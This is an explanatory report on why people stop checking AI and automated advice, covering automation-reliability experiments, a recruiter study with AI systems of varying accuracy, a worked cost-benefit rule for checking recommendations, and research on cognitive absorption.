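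Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window and pumped fuel between tanks to keep the levels steady. Meanwhile, a computer monitored four gauges for malfunctions. When it detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer drifting and press a key. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

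For half the participants, the computer caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the other half, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the computer's misses they caught. From the second block on, the group with constant reliability caught significantly fewer. The group with varying reliability was soon catching more than 80%, while the other group's detection rate stayed low.

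Parasuraman and colleagues explain the result with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*. People form a view of a device when they first use it, and each similar encounter strengthens that view. Nothing prompts them to reconsider if the automation behaves the same way in every block, but if it catches nearly everything for ten minutes and then misses almost half, they have to stay open-minded and keep looking at the gauges.

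The results don't support the idea that people with varying automation did better because they had more practice at catching failures. People with varying automation had an average of four and a half automation misses to catch per block, while people with constantly poor automation had seven and still did worse. Parasuraman and colleagues also found no significant difference between people whose computer always caught 14 malfunctions and people whose computer always caught 9. With only about six people at each level, though, they could have overlooked a moderate difference.

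This complicates the idea that people withdraw attention because a system seems accurate. An automatic monitor that missed seven faults every ten minutes can hardly have seemed accurate to anyone watching it. Perhaps the participants decided early that it was good enough and then saw too few of its failures to change their minds. The experiment shows only which faults they caught, so it can't confirm what they believed. If this explanation is right, a ranking of the same middling quality every week would give the recruiter less reason to look closely than one that is excellent some weeks and poor in others.

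When the researchers made monitoring the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. Participants could therefore watch the gauges, and neglected them only when two other tasks also needed attention. This looks more like a decision about where to look than idleness, and the instructions encouraged that decision. *Humans and Automation*, a later review, lists workload among the factors that affect how well people monitor machines, along with reliability, consistency and how noticeable the signs of the machine's state are. In the flight simulation, the most noticeable sign was a green light that stayed on while the computer was failing.

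In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning, so participants had to catch every malfunction themselves. People who were used to constant reliability then caught more than before, but still fewer than the others. They had apparently noticed that something was wrong, but they did not fully return to watching the gauges.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

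The most direct test of whether better AI makes people try less comes from *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, who hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform. Each recruiter screened 44 applications for a software job and had to select applicants based only on strong mathematical ability. They received their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

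Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he could check every decision against a real score, which is rarely possible in recruitment. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three systems. Two were algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier study, one right about 75% of the time and the other about 85%. The third reported the correct answer. Recruiters read a description of their system, including its accuracy (more than 99% for the third).

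They judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with the AI, and after each of these twelve they learned whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, which had no feedback. To measure effort, Dell'Acqua recorded how long recruiters spent on each application and how many times they clicked to open parts of it, such as education. He measured accuracy both as the share of correct decisions and on a ten-point scale that also took the recruiters' confidence into account. After he excluded 19 people who failed an attention check, the results were approximately these:

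| AI assistance | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Recruiters followed the better systems more often, so the descriptions, the practice round or both had changed what they believed. People with the 75% system spent about ten seconds longer on each application than anyone else, which was the clearest difference in effort. Dell'Acqua takes this as evidence that people "fall asleep at the wheel" when the AI is too good, because effort then brings less benefit.

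Recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, and they opened as many parts of it. These measures suggest that the worse AI made people work harder than they would have alone, rather than that the better AI made them work less. Recruiters with the 85% system also had a recommendation to read, so the same total time could mean slightly less attention to the application itself. But the experiment doesn't show that an AI system with high stated accuracy makes people put in less effort than they would alone.

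The evidence that the better system led to worse decisions is weak. The difference in correct decisions is one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = .52). Recruiters with the 75% system scored higher on the ten-point scale, but the difference was borderline significant (p = .06, or .05 with further controls). That scale gives the most points to people who are right and extremely confident. Recruiters who spend ten extra seconds on an application may well feel surer of their decisions, so part of the gap could be a difference in confidence.

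The averages hint that recruiters scrutinised the worse system more effectively. A rough estimate, based on how often recruiters followed the AI and how often they were right, is that they accepted about half of the wrong advice from the 85% system and about one piece in twenty from the 75% system. The second figure is hard to believe, because recruiters without AI misjudged 28% of the applicants, and the system was described as making its mistakes on close calls. Dell'Acqua does not report these rates, and small errors in the averages would change them a lot. They would be worth calculating properly from the original data, since the experiment is about over-reliance.

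Another problem, which Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration*, is that the descriptions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. Recruiters were told that the 85% system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the 75% system had performed "well" and made "some". Collins doubts that people respond much to the difference between 75% and 85% and suspects that the words mattered more, if anything did. The eight practice applications probably didn't make the difference in accuracy clear, since the better system would have made about one mistake in them and the worse one about two. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of these cues and can't show which of them the recruiters responded to.

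Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also draws the opposite practical lesson, and on a narrow prediction task would rather remove the recruiters than make them more attentive. With the 85% system, the recruiters' interventions reduced accuracy from 85% to 74%. Removing them makes sense if only mathematical ability matters, but most employers also want to know things about an applicant that the software may not measure.

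People can stay engaged even when they believe an AI system is highly accurate, as the recruiters with the nearly perfect system did. They knew the system was right more than 99% of the time and had eight chances to confirm it, but they still spent 19 seconds on each application and overruled the AI in about 15% of cases. They were almost always wrong to overrule it, so they would have done better to think less.

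Later accounts tend to overstate how conclusive the experiment was. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking" and reports that recruiters with the 75% system learned its weaknesses and improved. Dell'Acqua also mentions such learning in his abstract, but in his tables their advantage over recruiters without AI fell slightly, from 3.3 percentage points in the first 16 of the main applications to 3.1 in the last 16. Their extra time fell from 12.5 seconds to 7.8. They may have become more efficient, or their vigilance may have started to wear off. Thirty-two applications are too few to show whether it would have lasted through a working week.

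### Looking without noticing

People can also keep checking but pay less attention, which measures of time and clicks can miss. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 people searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half worked on boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first. Both groups searched about as much of the boards and took about as long, but late in the experiment, the people who worked after the robot found fewer defects. They may have looked at the defects without noticing them.

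If that interpretation is right, a recruiter could open every application, spend her usual 20 seconds on each and still miss the overlapping dates in one of them. Her employer would see nothing unusual in the log. The interpretation would also mean that Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 85% system could have been less attentive than the recruiters without AI, even though the two groups' times and clicks were the same.

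Cymek and colleagues compared working after a robot with working alone, but did not vary the robot's accuracy. They designed the experiment with *social loafing* in mind. This is people's tendency to try less hard when they share responsibility for a result, whoever they share it with. The inspectors may have relaxed because the robot seemed good at its job, or simply because they shared the work.

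### Studies that did not vary accuracy

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey led by Microsoft researchers, collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

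This correlation is consistent with perceived accuracy lowering engagement, but a survey cannot show that it does. Differences in how easy the tasks were could produce the same correlation. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email will be confident that it can and will see little to think about, without either causing the other. The measure is also weak because people reported their own thinking afterwards. A worker who trusted the AI completely may forget checks she made out of habit, and one who prides herself on her judgement may remember checks she never made.

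Xu and colleagues developed their model of offloading and uncritical acceptance from interviews with 45 professionals. Their study has a similar limitation, because it did not give some professionals a more accurate system than others. Someone who is short of time could offload more and check less for that reason, however accurate she thinks the system is.

Perceived accuracy can also change when the system doesn't. *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias*, by Roeder and colleagues, describes an EEG experiment in which 34 people judged whether pictures of faces were real or AI-generated. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was an AI system's independent verdict. The researchers had programmed it to agree with them 75% of the time and disagree at random otherwise. Participants rated the system's reliability at regular intervals and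 never learned which answers were correct.

The rate of agreement was the same in every block, yet some participants' ratings rose or fell considerably. Brain activity was related to these changes mainly before the verdict appeared, while people were still making up their own minds about the face. The researchers suggest that people judged the AI partly by their own certainty. If so, the recruiter might rate a ranking as more reliable after a morning of clear-cut applicants than after a morning of difficult ones, even though the software performed equally well on both.

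The reviewers had serious reservations about the study. Participants were right only about half the time, no better than guessing, and one reviewer questioned how hard they had tried. Another objected that the two verdicts were independent and the task involved no cooperation. The study didn't compare the AI with a non-AI partner, so the brain responses might occur with any uncertain feedback. The researchers replied that what mattered was whether participants took the task seriously, and promised to add evidence from interviews and questionnaires.

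The experiment may show something about how trust changes, but it cannot show that people think less when trust rises. Participants always answered before they saw the AI's verdict and could not change their answer afterward, so they could not rely on the advice or save effort by accepting it.

### Who disengages more

People differ in how readily they leave decisions to others, and this seems to carry over to AI. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 online volunteers to sort statements about food into facts and myths. To raise the stakes, they told participants to imagine that the facts would go into a pamphlet for a children's health organisation. Participants could choose to see ChatGPT's verdict on a statement and read its explanation. The researchers had generated both in advance so that everyone saw the same text.

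A questionnaire measured three ways of coping with the stress of a decision. *Vigilant* people gather information thoroughly before deciding, and *hypervigilant* people rush their decisions to relieve anxiety. *Buckpassers* leave the decision to someone else and agree with statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." People who tended more towards buckpassing were more likely to ask for ChatGPT's verdict, spent less time on its explanations and said they relied on it more. More vigilant people spent longer on the explanations.

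These are correlations too, and reading time is an imperfect sign of scrutiny. But personality is harder to assign at random than an accuracy figure, so a correlation may be the best evidence available. The result also suggests that people may disengage even if they don't think the system is accurate. A buckpasser might accept ChatGPT's verdict because she thinks it is right, or because she is glad not to decide. Telling her that the system makes mistakes would address only the first reason. Mei and colleagues note that people use all of these patterns and that circumstances influence which one they use, so even a conscientious recruiter might pass the buck when stressed.

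Cau and Spano compared people with high and low *need for cognition* (how much someone seeks out and enjoys mental effort) and found no significant differences in accuracy or cognitive load. Earlier studies had found such differences, but Cau and Spano suggest they may disappear when tasks are more complex.

Experience makes people more inclined to trust their own judgement, which can help or hurt them. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the benefit of the 75% system came mostly from recruiters who reported considerable recruitment experience. With the nearly perfect system, experienced recruiters gained 10.9 percentage points over those working without AI, while less experienced ones gained 16.8, presumably because the experienced recruiters overruled it more often. Recruiters who had used AI advice before spent 16 extra seconds on each application with the 75% system, compared with 7 for the rest.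 But each group included only about a dozen people who had used AI advice before, so a few unusually careful recruiters could account for the difference.

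## When checking a seemingly accurate system stops being worth the effort

Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the nearly perfect AI would have done better to accept all its recommendations, so putting less effort into a decision is not always a mistake. Whether it is depends on how often the AI is wrong, how good the person is at catching its errors, how serious an error would be and how much work checking takes.

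### A rule for when to check

Suppose the software recommends rejecting an applicant, and the recruiter is deciding whether to open the application and check. Let *p* be the chance, as she sees it, that the software is right. If it is wrong, her check has a chance *q* of correcting the error. If it is right, her check has a chance *f* of spoiling a correct answer, because she may talk herself out of it. A wrong decision costs *L*, and checking costs *c* in time and effort. Then:

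*checking pays when (1 − p)qL − pfL > c*

The first term is the loss she expects to prevent, and the second is the loss she expects to cause. Suppose a wrong decision causes a loss of 100, a check takes effort equivalent to a loss of 5, q is 0.6 and f is 0.02. These numbers are invented, and no experiment has measured all four for one task.

| Chance that the AI is right | Loss prevented | Damage done | Gain from checking | Gain minus effort |
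|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 12.0 | 1.6 | 10.4 | +5.4 |
| 0.85 | 9.0 | 1.7 | 7.3 | +2.3 |
| 0.90 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 4.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.95 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | −3.9 |

The break-even accuracy is (q − c/L) / (q + f), or about 0.887. She should check the recommendation if the system's accuracy is below that and accept it if the accuracy is above. If checking took half the effort, or the loss from a wrong decision doubled, the break-even accuracy would rise to about 0.93. If her checks caught only 30% of the errors, it would fall to 0.78. Someone who can't recognise the errors has little reason to look for them, though her manager may see this as laziness.

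Even a check that takes no effort does more harm than good once p exceeds q / (q + f), which is about 0.97 here. The limit is much lower for people who are quick to overrule the AI. If checking made 15% of correct answers wrong, roughly the rate at which Dell'Acqua's recruiters overruled the nearly perfect system, even effortless checking would stop helping at 0.80.

Now suppose the software is right 85% of the time, but the recruiter believes it is right 95% of the time. She expects a check to gain 1.1 and take effort worth 5, so she skips it. The check would actually gain 7.3, so even after counting the effort she saves, she loses 2.3 per decision on average. Over 200 applications that comes to 460, the equivalent of four or five wrong decisions. Her only error is overestimating the software's accuracy, so telling her the true figure would probably help more than urging her to be more conscientious.

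Underestimating the software's accuracy can cause an even larger loss. If the software is right 95% of the time and she believes it is right only 85% of the time, she checks everything and loses 3.9 per decision. A company that counts only the errors its staff miss would never notice this loss.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a similar rule for someone who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem alone. She accepts if

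*P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ / (γ + β)*

where the two probabilities are the AI's accuracy and her own, λ is the cost of her effort, γ is the reward for being right and β is the penalty for being wrong. This is the checking rule for a check that consists of redoing the whole task. Redoing the task pays only if she is more accurate than the AI. A more selective check can also help people who are less accurate than the AI, as long as they catch many of its errors and spoil few of its correct answers.

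If working alone takes effort worth 5 and a total of 100 is at stake, someone who would be right 84% of the time alone should accept advice that is right 80% of the time. Holstein and colleagues call this over-reliance and note that it can happen even when people are rational and fully informed. But the saved effort has value, and the person's employer might well agree that four percentage points of accuracy don't justify an extra afternoon's work. Over-reliance is a problem mainly if the person's own reward and penalty are much smaller than the consequences for everyone else.

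### Do people weigh effort against accuracy?

People seem to weigh mental effort against rewards, even though they don't work out this formula before every decision. Psychologists study this as *effort discounting*. If someone prefers $0.80 for an easy task to $1 for a hard one, the extra effort has reduced the value of the reward to her by at least 20 cents. If a person dislikes mental effort more, c is higher, so she will stop checking at a lower level of system accuracy.

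*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this account for AI advice. Earlier experiments had found that explanations did not make people less likely to accept wrong advice. Many researchers blamed cognitive biases or misplaced trust, but Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations had not saved people enough work. For example, if an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists its guess for each ingredient, checking the list takes about as much effort as estimating the calories from scratch.

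The researchers ran five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Participants got feedback on their answers during practice but not in the main part. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, to keep differences in trust from affecting the results.

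The mazes were grids of 10 × 10 (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) and 50 × 50 (hard) squares. When participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions on the medium mazes than on the easy ones. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and this route went through a wall when the AI was wrong. Highlighting made no clear difference on the easy and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on the hard ones.

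Other participants got the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze themselves. On both the medium and hard mazes, they over-relied more than people who had highlighting. They did no better than people who had no explanation. In the most obvious version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.

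To test the effect of reward, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people for each hard maze they solved correctly, at one cent for half the mazes and 50 cents for the other half. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate, but the estimated effect was less than half that of highlighting the route (0.93 against 2.47 in the researchers' statistical models). So making errors easier to see may work better than raising the reward for finding them, at least when the rewards are small.

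The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. People chose between solving a maze for 100 credits without an explanation and solving it for fewer credits with one. The offer then rose or fell depending on what they chose. They gave up about 17 credits more for highlighting on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions. As the theory predicts, people gave up credits to avoid effort.

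The amounts are less reliable. Under the paper's formula, someone who accepts 50 credits for the explanation is next offered 25, but if she accepts that too, the offer rises to 37.5. If the researchers used this formula, the method would underestimate how much some people were willing to give up. The paper also describes the harder option sometimes as working with the AI's suggestion and sometimes as working alone.

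The experiment with the bonus is the best evidence that people choose how much to check, because the mazes looked the same whatever the bonus. The other results have simpler explanations. Anyone who glances at a line that runs through a wall can see the problem without deciding that checking is worth the effort. In terms of the rule, highlighting probably increased q as well as reducing c. Someone who accepts a wrong exit on a 50 × 50 maze may have decided not to check, or may have tried and lost track of the path.

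The comparison between highlighting and written directions was also not randomized, because the researchers recruited the people with written directions later and compared them with participants from the first experiment. The researchers expected the effect of explanations on hard mazes to depend on how much people enjoy mental effort, but found no evidence that it did. The experiments varied the effort and benefit of checking but not p, since the AI's accuracy was always 80%, so they don't show whether people check less when they believe a system is more accurate.

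### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have directly replicated the maze experiments, but more recent studies have tested parts of the account. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people identify objects in 30 distorted photographs with advice from an AI. They chose ten photographs on which people usually did better than the AI, ten on which the AI did better and ten on which the two did about equally well. Participants could see how confident the AI was. They had only five minutes, so they could not study every photograph closely.

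One group received six pence for each correct answer. A second received three pence, plus three more if they had solved the problem themselves. A third received three pence, plus six more if they had solved the problem themselves when the AI's confidence was low. The third scheme reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy, while the second led people to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy. Both results suggest that people respond to what they gain by thinking.

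*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment on answers from language models. Explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People over-relied less when the answers cited sources or when incorrect explanations contained inconsistencies. This fits the cost-benefit account, since sources make checking quicker and inconsistencies give readers a reason to check. An explanation with neither may only make the answer seem more authoritative.

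The evidence on difficulty is mixed. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites work by Toker and Akgun, who found that more complex tasks can reduce reliance on generative AI, but people in the maze experiments relied on AI more as the mazes got harder. The cost-benefit rule fits both results. A harder task takes more effort to check, but people may also expect the AI to make more mistakes, so they could check either less or more. Unless researchers measure changes in both effort and expected mistakes, the rule can explain almost any result after the fact.

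Cao (2026) registered a trial, *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations*, that may help show when checking AI advice stops being worth the effort. She plans to recruit about 600 people, half in China and half in the United States, and give each of them eight reasoning and decision-making tasks with AI advice. The tasks are either easy or difficult, and the advice is either correct or incorrect. The experiment is due to run until November 2026, and the registration lists no results.

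The trial should show whether wrong advice does more damage on difficult tasks. However, its main measure is whether the final answer is correct, which can't distinguish people who didn't check the advice from people who checked but still got it wrong. It also has no condition without AI, so it won't show how many people who got a difficult task wrong would have done so anyway.

### Habits of trust

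The rule assumes the recruiter has a separate estimate of p for each applicant. But forming these estimates takes effort too, and for 200 similar applications she could put more effort into deciding what to check than into checking. It's easier to form a general opinion of the software and apply it to every applicant. This usually works well, but it means she may not react when a particular recommendation deserves less trust than usual. The participants in the flight simulation who kept missing failures may have relied on a general opinion they formed early.

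People can also pick up the habit of not checking from colleagues. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which people learn about an AI from each other as well as from experience. When simulated people saw others use the AI's output without checking it, they checked less themselves. In the riskiest settings, the effort required to check had a strong influence, but reducing it did not prevent checking from collapsing, because people still copied each other. It helped to make checks visible to others and to weaken the influence of people who didn't check.

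If real offices work like this, a recruiter might ignore a convenient link to the original application because nobody around her uses it. The simulation can't show that real offices do, since its results depend on how strongly the simulated people imitate each other, and its designers say that this strength still has to be estimated from records of real work. They also kept the AI's quality constant, so the simulated people never had to notice a good system getting worse.

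*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also reports that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour. Someone could take a warning seriously and still have no reason to act on it. Suppose a warning persuades the recruiter that the software is right 90% of the time instead of 95%. She now expects twice as many errors, but in the worked example checking is still not quite worth the effort. The finding therefore doesn't show that habit matters more than weighing the effort of checking against its benefit.

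### When AI gives people a reason to think

The checking rule treats a check as a single action that takes a fixed amount of effort. *Human and Machine*, a paper in Management Science by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, uses a more flexible theory called *rational inattention*. In this theory, people choose how closely to examine a case and which errors to guard against. The more they reduce their uncertainty, the more effort it takes, so they stop when extra certainty is no longer worth the effort. In the paper's model, the machine provides accurate but sometimes incomplete information, which people absorb without effort.

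Boyacı and colleagues show that this information always makes decisions more accurate overall, although it can increase some kinds of error, such as false positives. It can also make people think harder when they have the least attention to spare, such as when they are under time pressure or doing several things at once.

Suppose 10 of 100 job applicants are suitable, and the software reliably identifies the 20 who have a required licence, including all 10 suitable ones. Without the software, a very busy recruiter might reject everyone unread, because a one-in-ten chance isn't worth her time. With it, she can reject 80 people immediately, and each of the remaining 20 has an even chance of being suitable. Those applications are worth reading, so the software increases her effort. A recruiter with more time would have read all 100 without the software, so it reduces her effort.

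In the standard version of the theory, let *L* be the value of a correct decision and *k* the cost of one unit of information. A person examines a case only if the chance she initially gives it lies between these two values:

*1 / (1 + e^(L/k))* and *1 / (1 + e^(−L/k))*

If the busy recruiter's L/k is 2, her range is 12% to 88%. A 10% chance that an applicant is suitable falls outside that range, which is why she rejected everyone before she had the software. With the software, the chance is 50% for each of the 20 applications, so she examines them until she is 88% sure either way. She makes two or three mistakes and is right about 98 times out of 100, compared with 90 when she rejected everyone. But about half her mistakes are now invitations to unsuitable people, which she never sent before. If the other recruiter's L/k is 4, her range is 2% to 98%, so she would examine every application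 even without the software. Using it cuts her total effort by about half.

The theory may explain why people in the gambling experiment apparently gave up without advice and kept trying with it. It also shows how one study could find more effort with AI and another less, and both be right, if the participants in one were under more pressure. But the machine in *Human and Machine* never gives false information, so the model can't show when people should check for errors. Real advice also takes effort to read, as the students using Gemini found.

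*Beyond the Black Box*, by the same researchers, covers a machine that can be wrong and explains its recommendations. The explanations affect how reliable the person using it thinks it is. Slightly informative explanations don't change her accuracy or her reliance, but they reduce her effort. More informative ones improve accuracy by reducing over-reliance, though she also rejects more correct advice. They can also increase her effort when she is short of time, the task is complex and she doubts the machine, which is when she most needs an explanation and has the least attention for reading one.

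Both papers work out what someone would do if she allocated her attention as well as possible. Real people may allocate it less well, especially if they misjudge the effort of checking as badly as they misjudge the time AI saves them. Yu and colleagues asked only about whole tasks, so their study of the speedup illusion doesn't show whether people misjudge the effort of checking.

### When it is a mistake to stop checking

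Even a poor system is sometimes not worth checking. With the numbers in the worked example, checking is never worthwhile if the loss from a wrong decision is less than about 8, however often the AI is wrong. A recruiter who asks the software to suggest a subject line for an email can reasonably take the first one that looks acceptable. She can also reasonably stop checking if the software has a long record on similar cases and she has learned how they turned out. She will accept some wrong advice, but avoiding those errors would not justify the effort of checking everything.

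If a user stops checking because she has overestimated the software's accuracy, she may never find out, since she now sees fewer of the errors that would change her mind. A rule that weighs the effort of a check only against its benefit to the current decision leaves this out. She also learns about the software by checking it, so a few checks can be worthwhile even when the effort of each one seems to outweigh its benefit to that decision.

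However, she may need to make many checks. Suppose she checks 20 applications with the same q and f as before. If the software is right 85% of the time, she should expect to overrule it about twice, and if it is right 95% of the time, about once. That difference is too small for her to learn much from. Across all 200 applications, the figures would be about 21 and 10, but few people will check 200 recommendations from a system they already trust. Her employer could instead collect results from several recruiters' checks.

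The rule's result can also depend on whose losses it counts. If the software wrongly rejects a good applicant, he loses a job and the company loses a good employee, but the recruiter may lose nothing. Suppose only 20 of the 100 units of loss fall on her. At p = 0.80, she gains about 2 units from a check that takes 5 units of effort, so she has no personal reason to make it. The check would be worth making if everyone's losses were counted, so she may check too little even if she knows exactly how accurate the software is.

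*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) suggests that some decision-makers prefer AI systems that don't show their reasoning, especially when their own money and morals are at stake. If so, a clearer explanation won't help much, because they would rather not read it. Personal interests can also lead people to reject good advice. A recruiter who worries that the software will replace her might overrule it to show that she is still useful.

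It is also a mistake to stop checking everywhere when the errors are concentrated in unusual cases. The software that was right about 180 of the 200 applicants was right about only 11 of the 20 career-changers. With the costs in the worked example, the results of three ways of checking it would be:

| Applications she checks | Gain from checking | Cost of effort | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
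| All 200 | 840 | 1,000 | −160 |
| Only the 20 career-changers | 518 | 100 | +418 |

If she goes by the overall accuracy of 90%, she will check nobody, which is better than checking everybody but much worse than checking only the career-changers. Her checks might catch a smaller share of the errors among career-changers, because unusual careers may be harder to judge. But even if they caught only 30% of those errors, each check would gain 12.4 and cost 5.

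The example is easy because the recruiter can see a career change in an application and knows that it matters. The software might instead do badly with people who trained abroad, or with applications in an unusual format, perhaps without anyone noticing. She can't target her checks until she knows where the software does badly, and to find that out, someone has to check some applications that look ordinary.

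## Cognitive absorption and its use of attention

The checking rule assumes that the recruiter has attention to spare and chooses whether to use it to check. If she has been engrossed in the software for an hour, she may never consider whether to check. Researchers have claimed that such cognitive absorption takes up all of a person's attention and also that it makes work feel easier, two claims that seem to conflict.

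### From hypnosis to software

The idea of absorption comes from research on personality and hypnosis. Tellegen and Atkinson's 1974 paper *Openness to Absorbing and Self-Altering Experiences* presents it as a trait related to hypnotic susceptibility. People high in this trait are prone to episodes of total attention, in which one object takes up all their attentional resources and things that would normally distract them don't. The questionnaire that Tellegen and colleagues developed covers experiences such as vivid mental images and getting lost in thought.

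A recruiter may be engrossed in her work on Tuesday and bored by it on Wednesday. A stable trait can't explain that change, so later researchers distinguished absorption as a trait from absorption as a passing state. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi described a similar state, *flow*, in which people concentrate intensely, feel in control, stop being self-conscious and lose their normal sense of time. It can happen during physical activities, mathematics or programming.

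Trevino and Webster applied flow to computer use in 1992, keeping control, focused attention, curiosity and interest but leaving out the sense of time. Five years later, Webster and Ho dropped control as well and called the remaining three "cognitive engagement". The name can be confusing because their version doesn't include weighing evidence or testing advice, so a recruiter could score high on it just by finding the software fascinating.

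Agarwal and Karahanna (2000), in *Time Flies When You're Having Fun*, put the lost sense of time back. They divided cognitive absorption into five dimensions. The examples show how each might look when the recruiter works with an AI system:

| Dimension | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal dissociation | Losing track of time while using the software | She means to adjust the filters for ten minutes and looks up after an hour |
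| Focused immersion | Being so involved that other demands on attention fade | She doesn't notice an email about a change to the job requirements |
| Heightened enjoyment | Taking pleasure in using the software | She likes having a chatbot write candidate profiles and asks for more than she needs |
| Control | Feeling in charge of the interaction | She gives experience more weight, watches the list rearrange and feels that the shortlist is her own |
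| Curiosity | Wanting to explore what the software can do | She wonders who would come top without the degree requirement, and tries it |

Removing the degree requirement might bring up a good candidate she would otherwise have missed. Her sense of control might mislead her, though, because she chose how much weight to give experience but not what the software counts as experience.

### A survey about the Web

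Agarwal and Karahanna wanted to know why people take up new technology. They surveyed business students in a required statistics class, and all 288 students present completed the questionnaire. The students were 23 years old on average and had used the Web for almost four years. They rated their agreement with 20 statements about absorption, such as "Time flies when I am using the Web", and with other statements about how easy and useful they found the Web and whether they planned to keep using it.

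Students who were more absorbed found the Web easier to use and more useful, and they intended more strongly to keep using it. The students' confidence in using unfamiliar software explained 13.5% of the variation in how easy they found the Web to use. Adding absorption raised this to 46%.

Agarwal and Karahanna suggest that the link with usefulness arises because people justify their behaviour to themselves. Someone who has spent hours enjoying software would rather believe that it was useful than that she wasted her time. If so, the recruiter might come to think well of the ranking software after an enjoyable afternoon with it, even though she learned nothing about how often it is right.

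The students answered all the questions at once and from memory, so the survey can't show what caused what. Trevino and Webster had proposed the opposite direction, with ease of use leading to flow. The ease-of-use statements were about operating the Web, such as whether it was easy to learn and easy to get it to do what the student wanted, and not about how much mental effort a task took. So the survey can't show that absorption lightens mental work, although Agarwal and Karahanna argue that it does.

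In a later replication, *An Empirical Examination of Cognitive Absorption in a Computer-based Simulation Training Context*, Shah and Soror (2019) surveyed 251 students who had just spent three 20-minute rounds running an imaginary company with business software. They found a weaker relationship between absorption and ease of use, with a standardized coefficient of 0.27 compared with 0.59 in the original study. Absorption no longer had a direct effect on usefulness. These students had to use the software for their course and had never seen it before, whereas the original students had chosen to use the Web and knew it well.

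Absorption also seems less unified in Shah and Soror's data than a single score implies. Focused immersion correlated only weakly with losing track of time (0.18) and with enjoyment (0.21). Shah and Soror suggest that immersion played a smaller part in this setting because students had to keep talking to their teammates. Yet immersion correlated much more strongly with ease of use (0.43) than any other dimension did.

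### How work can take more attention and feel lighter

Agarwal and Karahanna cite Tellegen and Atkinson's view that the object of absorption consumes all of a person's attentional resources. They then argue that focused immersion *reduces* the burden of a task, because all those resources are available for it. They borrow a definition of mental workload as the difference between the resources a person allocates to a task and those the task uses. Taken literally, this would make workload rise as people allocate more attention. Their argument works only if a larger difference means less strain, so it makes more sense to call the difference a margin:

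*margin = attention given to the task − attention the task uses*

*attention left for everything else = total attention − attention given to the task*

With some invented numbers, both claims can be true of the same recruiter:

| | Distracted | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Total attention | 100 | 100 |
| Attention given to the task | 55 | 90 |
| Attention the task uses | 50 | 50 |
| Margin | 5 | 40 |
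| Left for everything else | 45 | 10 |

When someone is distracted, she has barely enough attention for the task and feels strained. Absorption gives her plenty, so the work feels lighter, but it leaves her much less for anything else. The task demands the same amount of attention either way, so her cognitive load, in the sense of demand, hasn't changed, though a workload questionnaire could still record a drop.

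The margin of 40 can help her decide if she is absorbed in choosing a candidate, because she can use it to compare applications and question the ranking. But if she is absorbed in adjusting the ranking, she may use it to try more filters.

Agarwal and Karahanna also offer a simpler explanation. Pleasant activities feel less taxing, and people willingly put more effort into them. If ease comes from the margin, absorption should help most in a noisy office, where the recruiter would otherwise divide her attention. If it comes from pleasure, absorption should help just as much in a quiet room, but an unpleasant decision should feel hard however absorbed she is.

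### What measurements of absorbed people show

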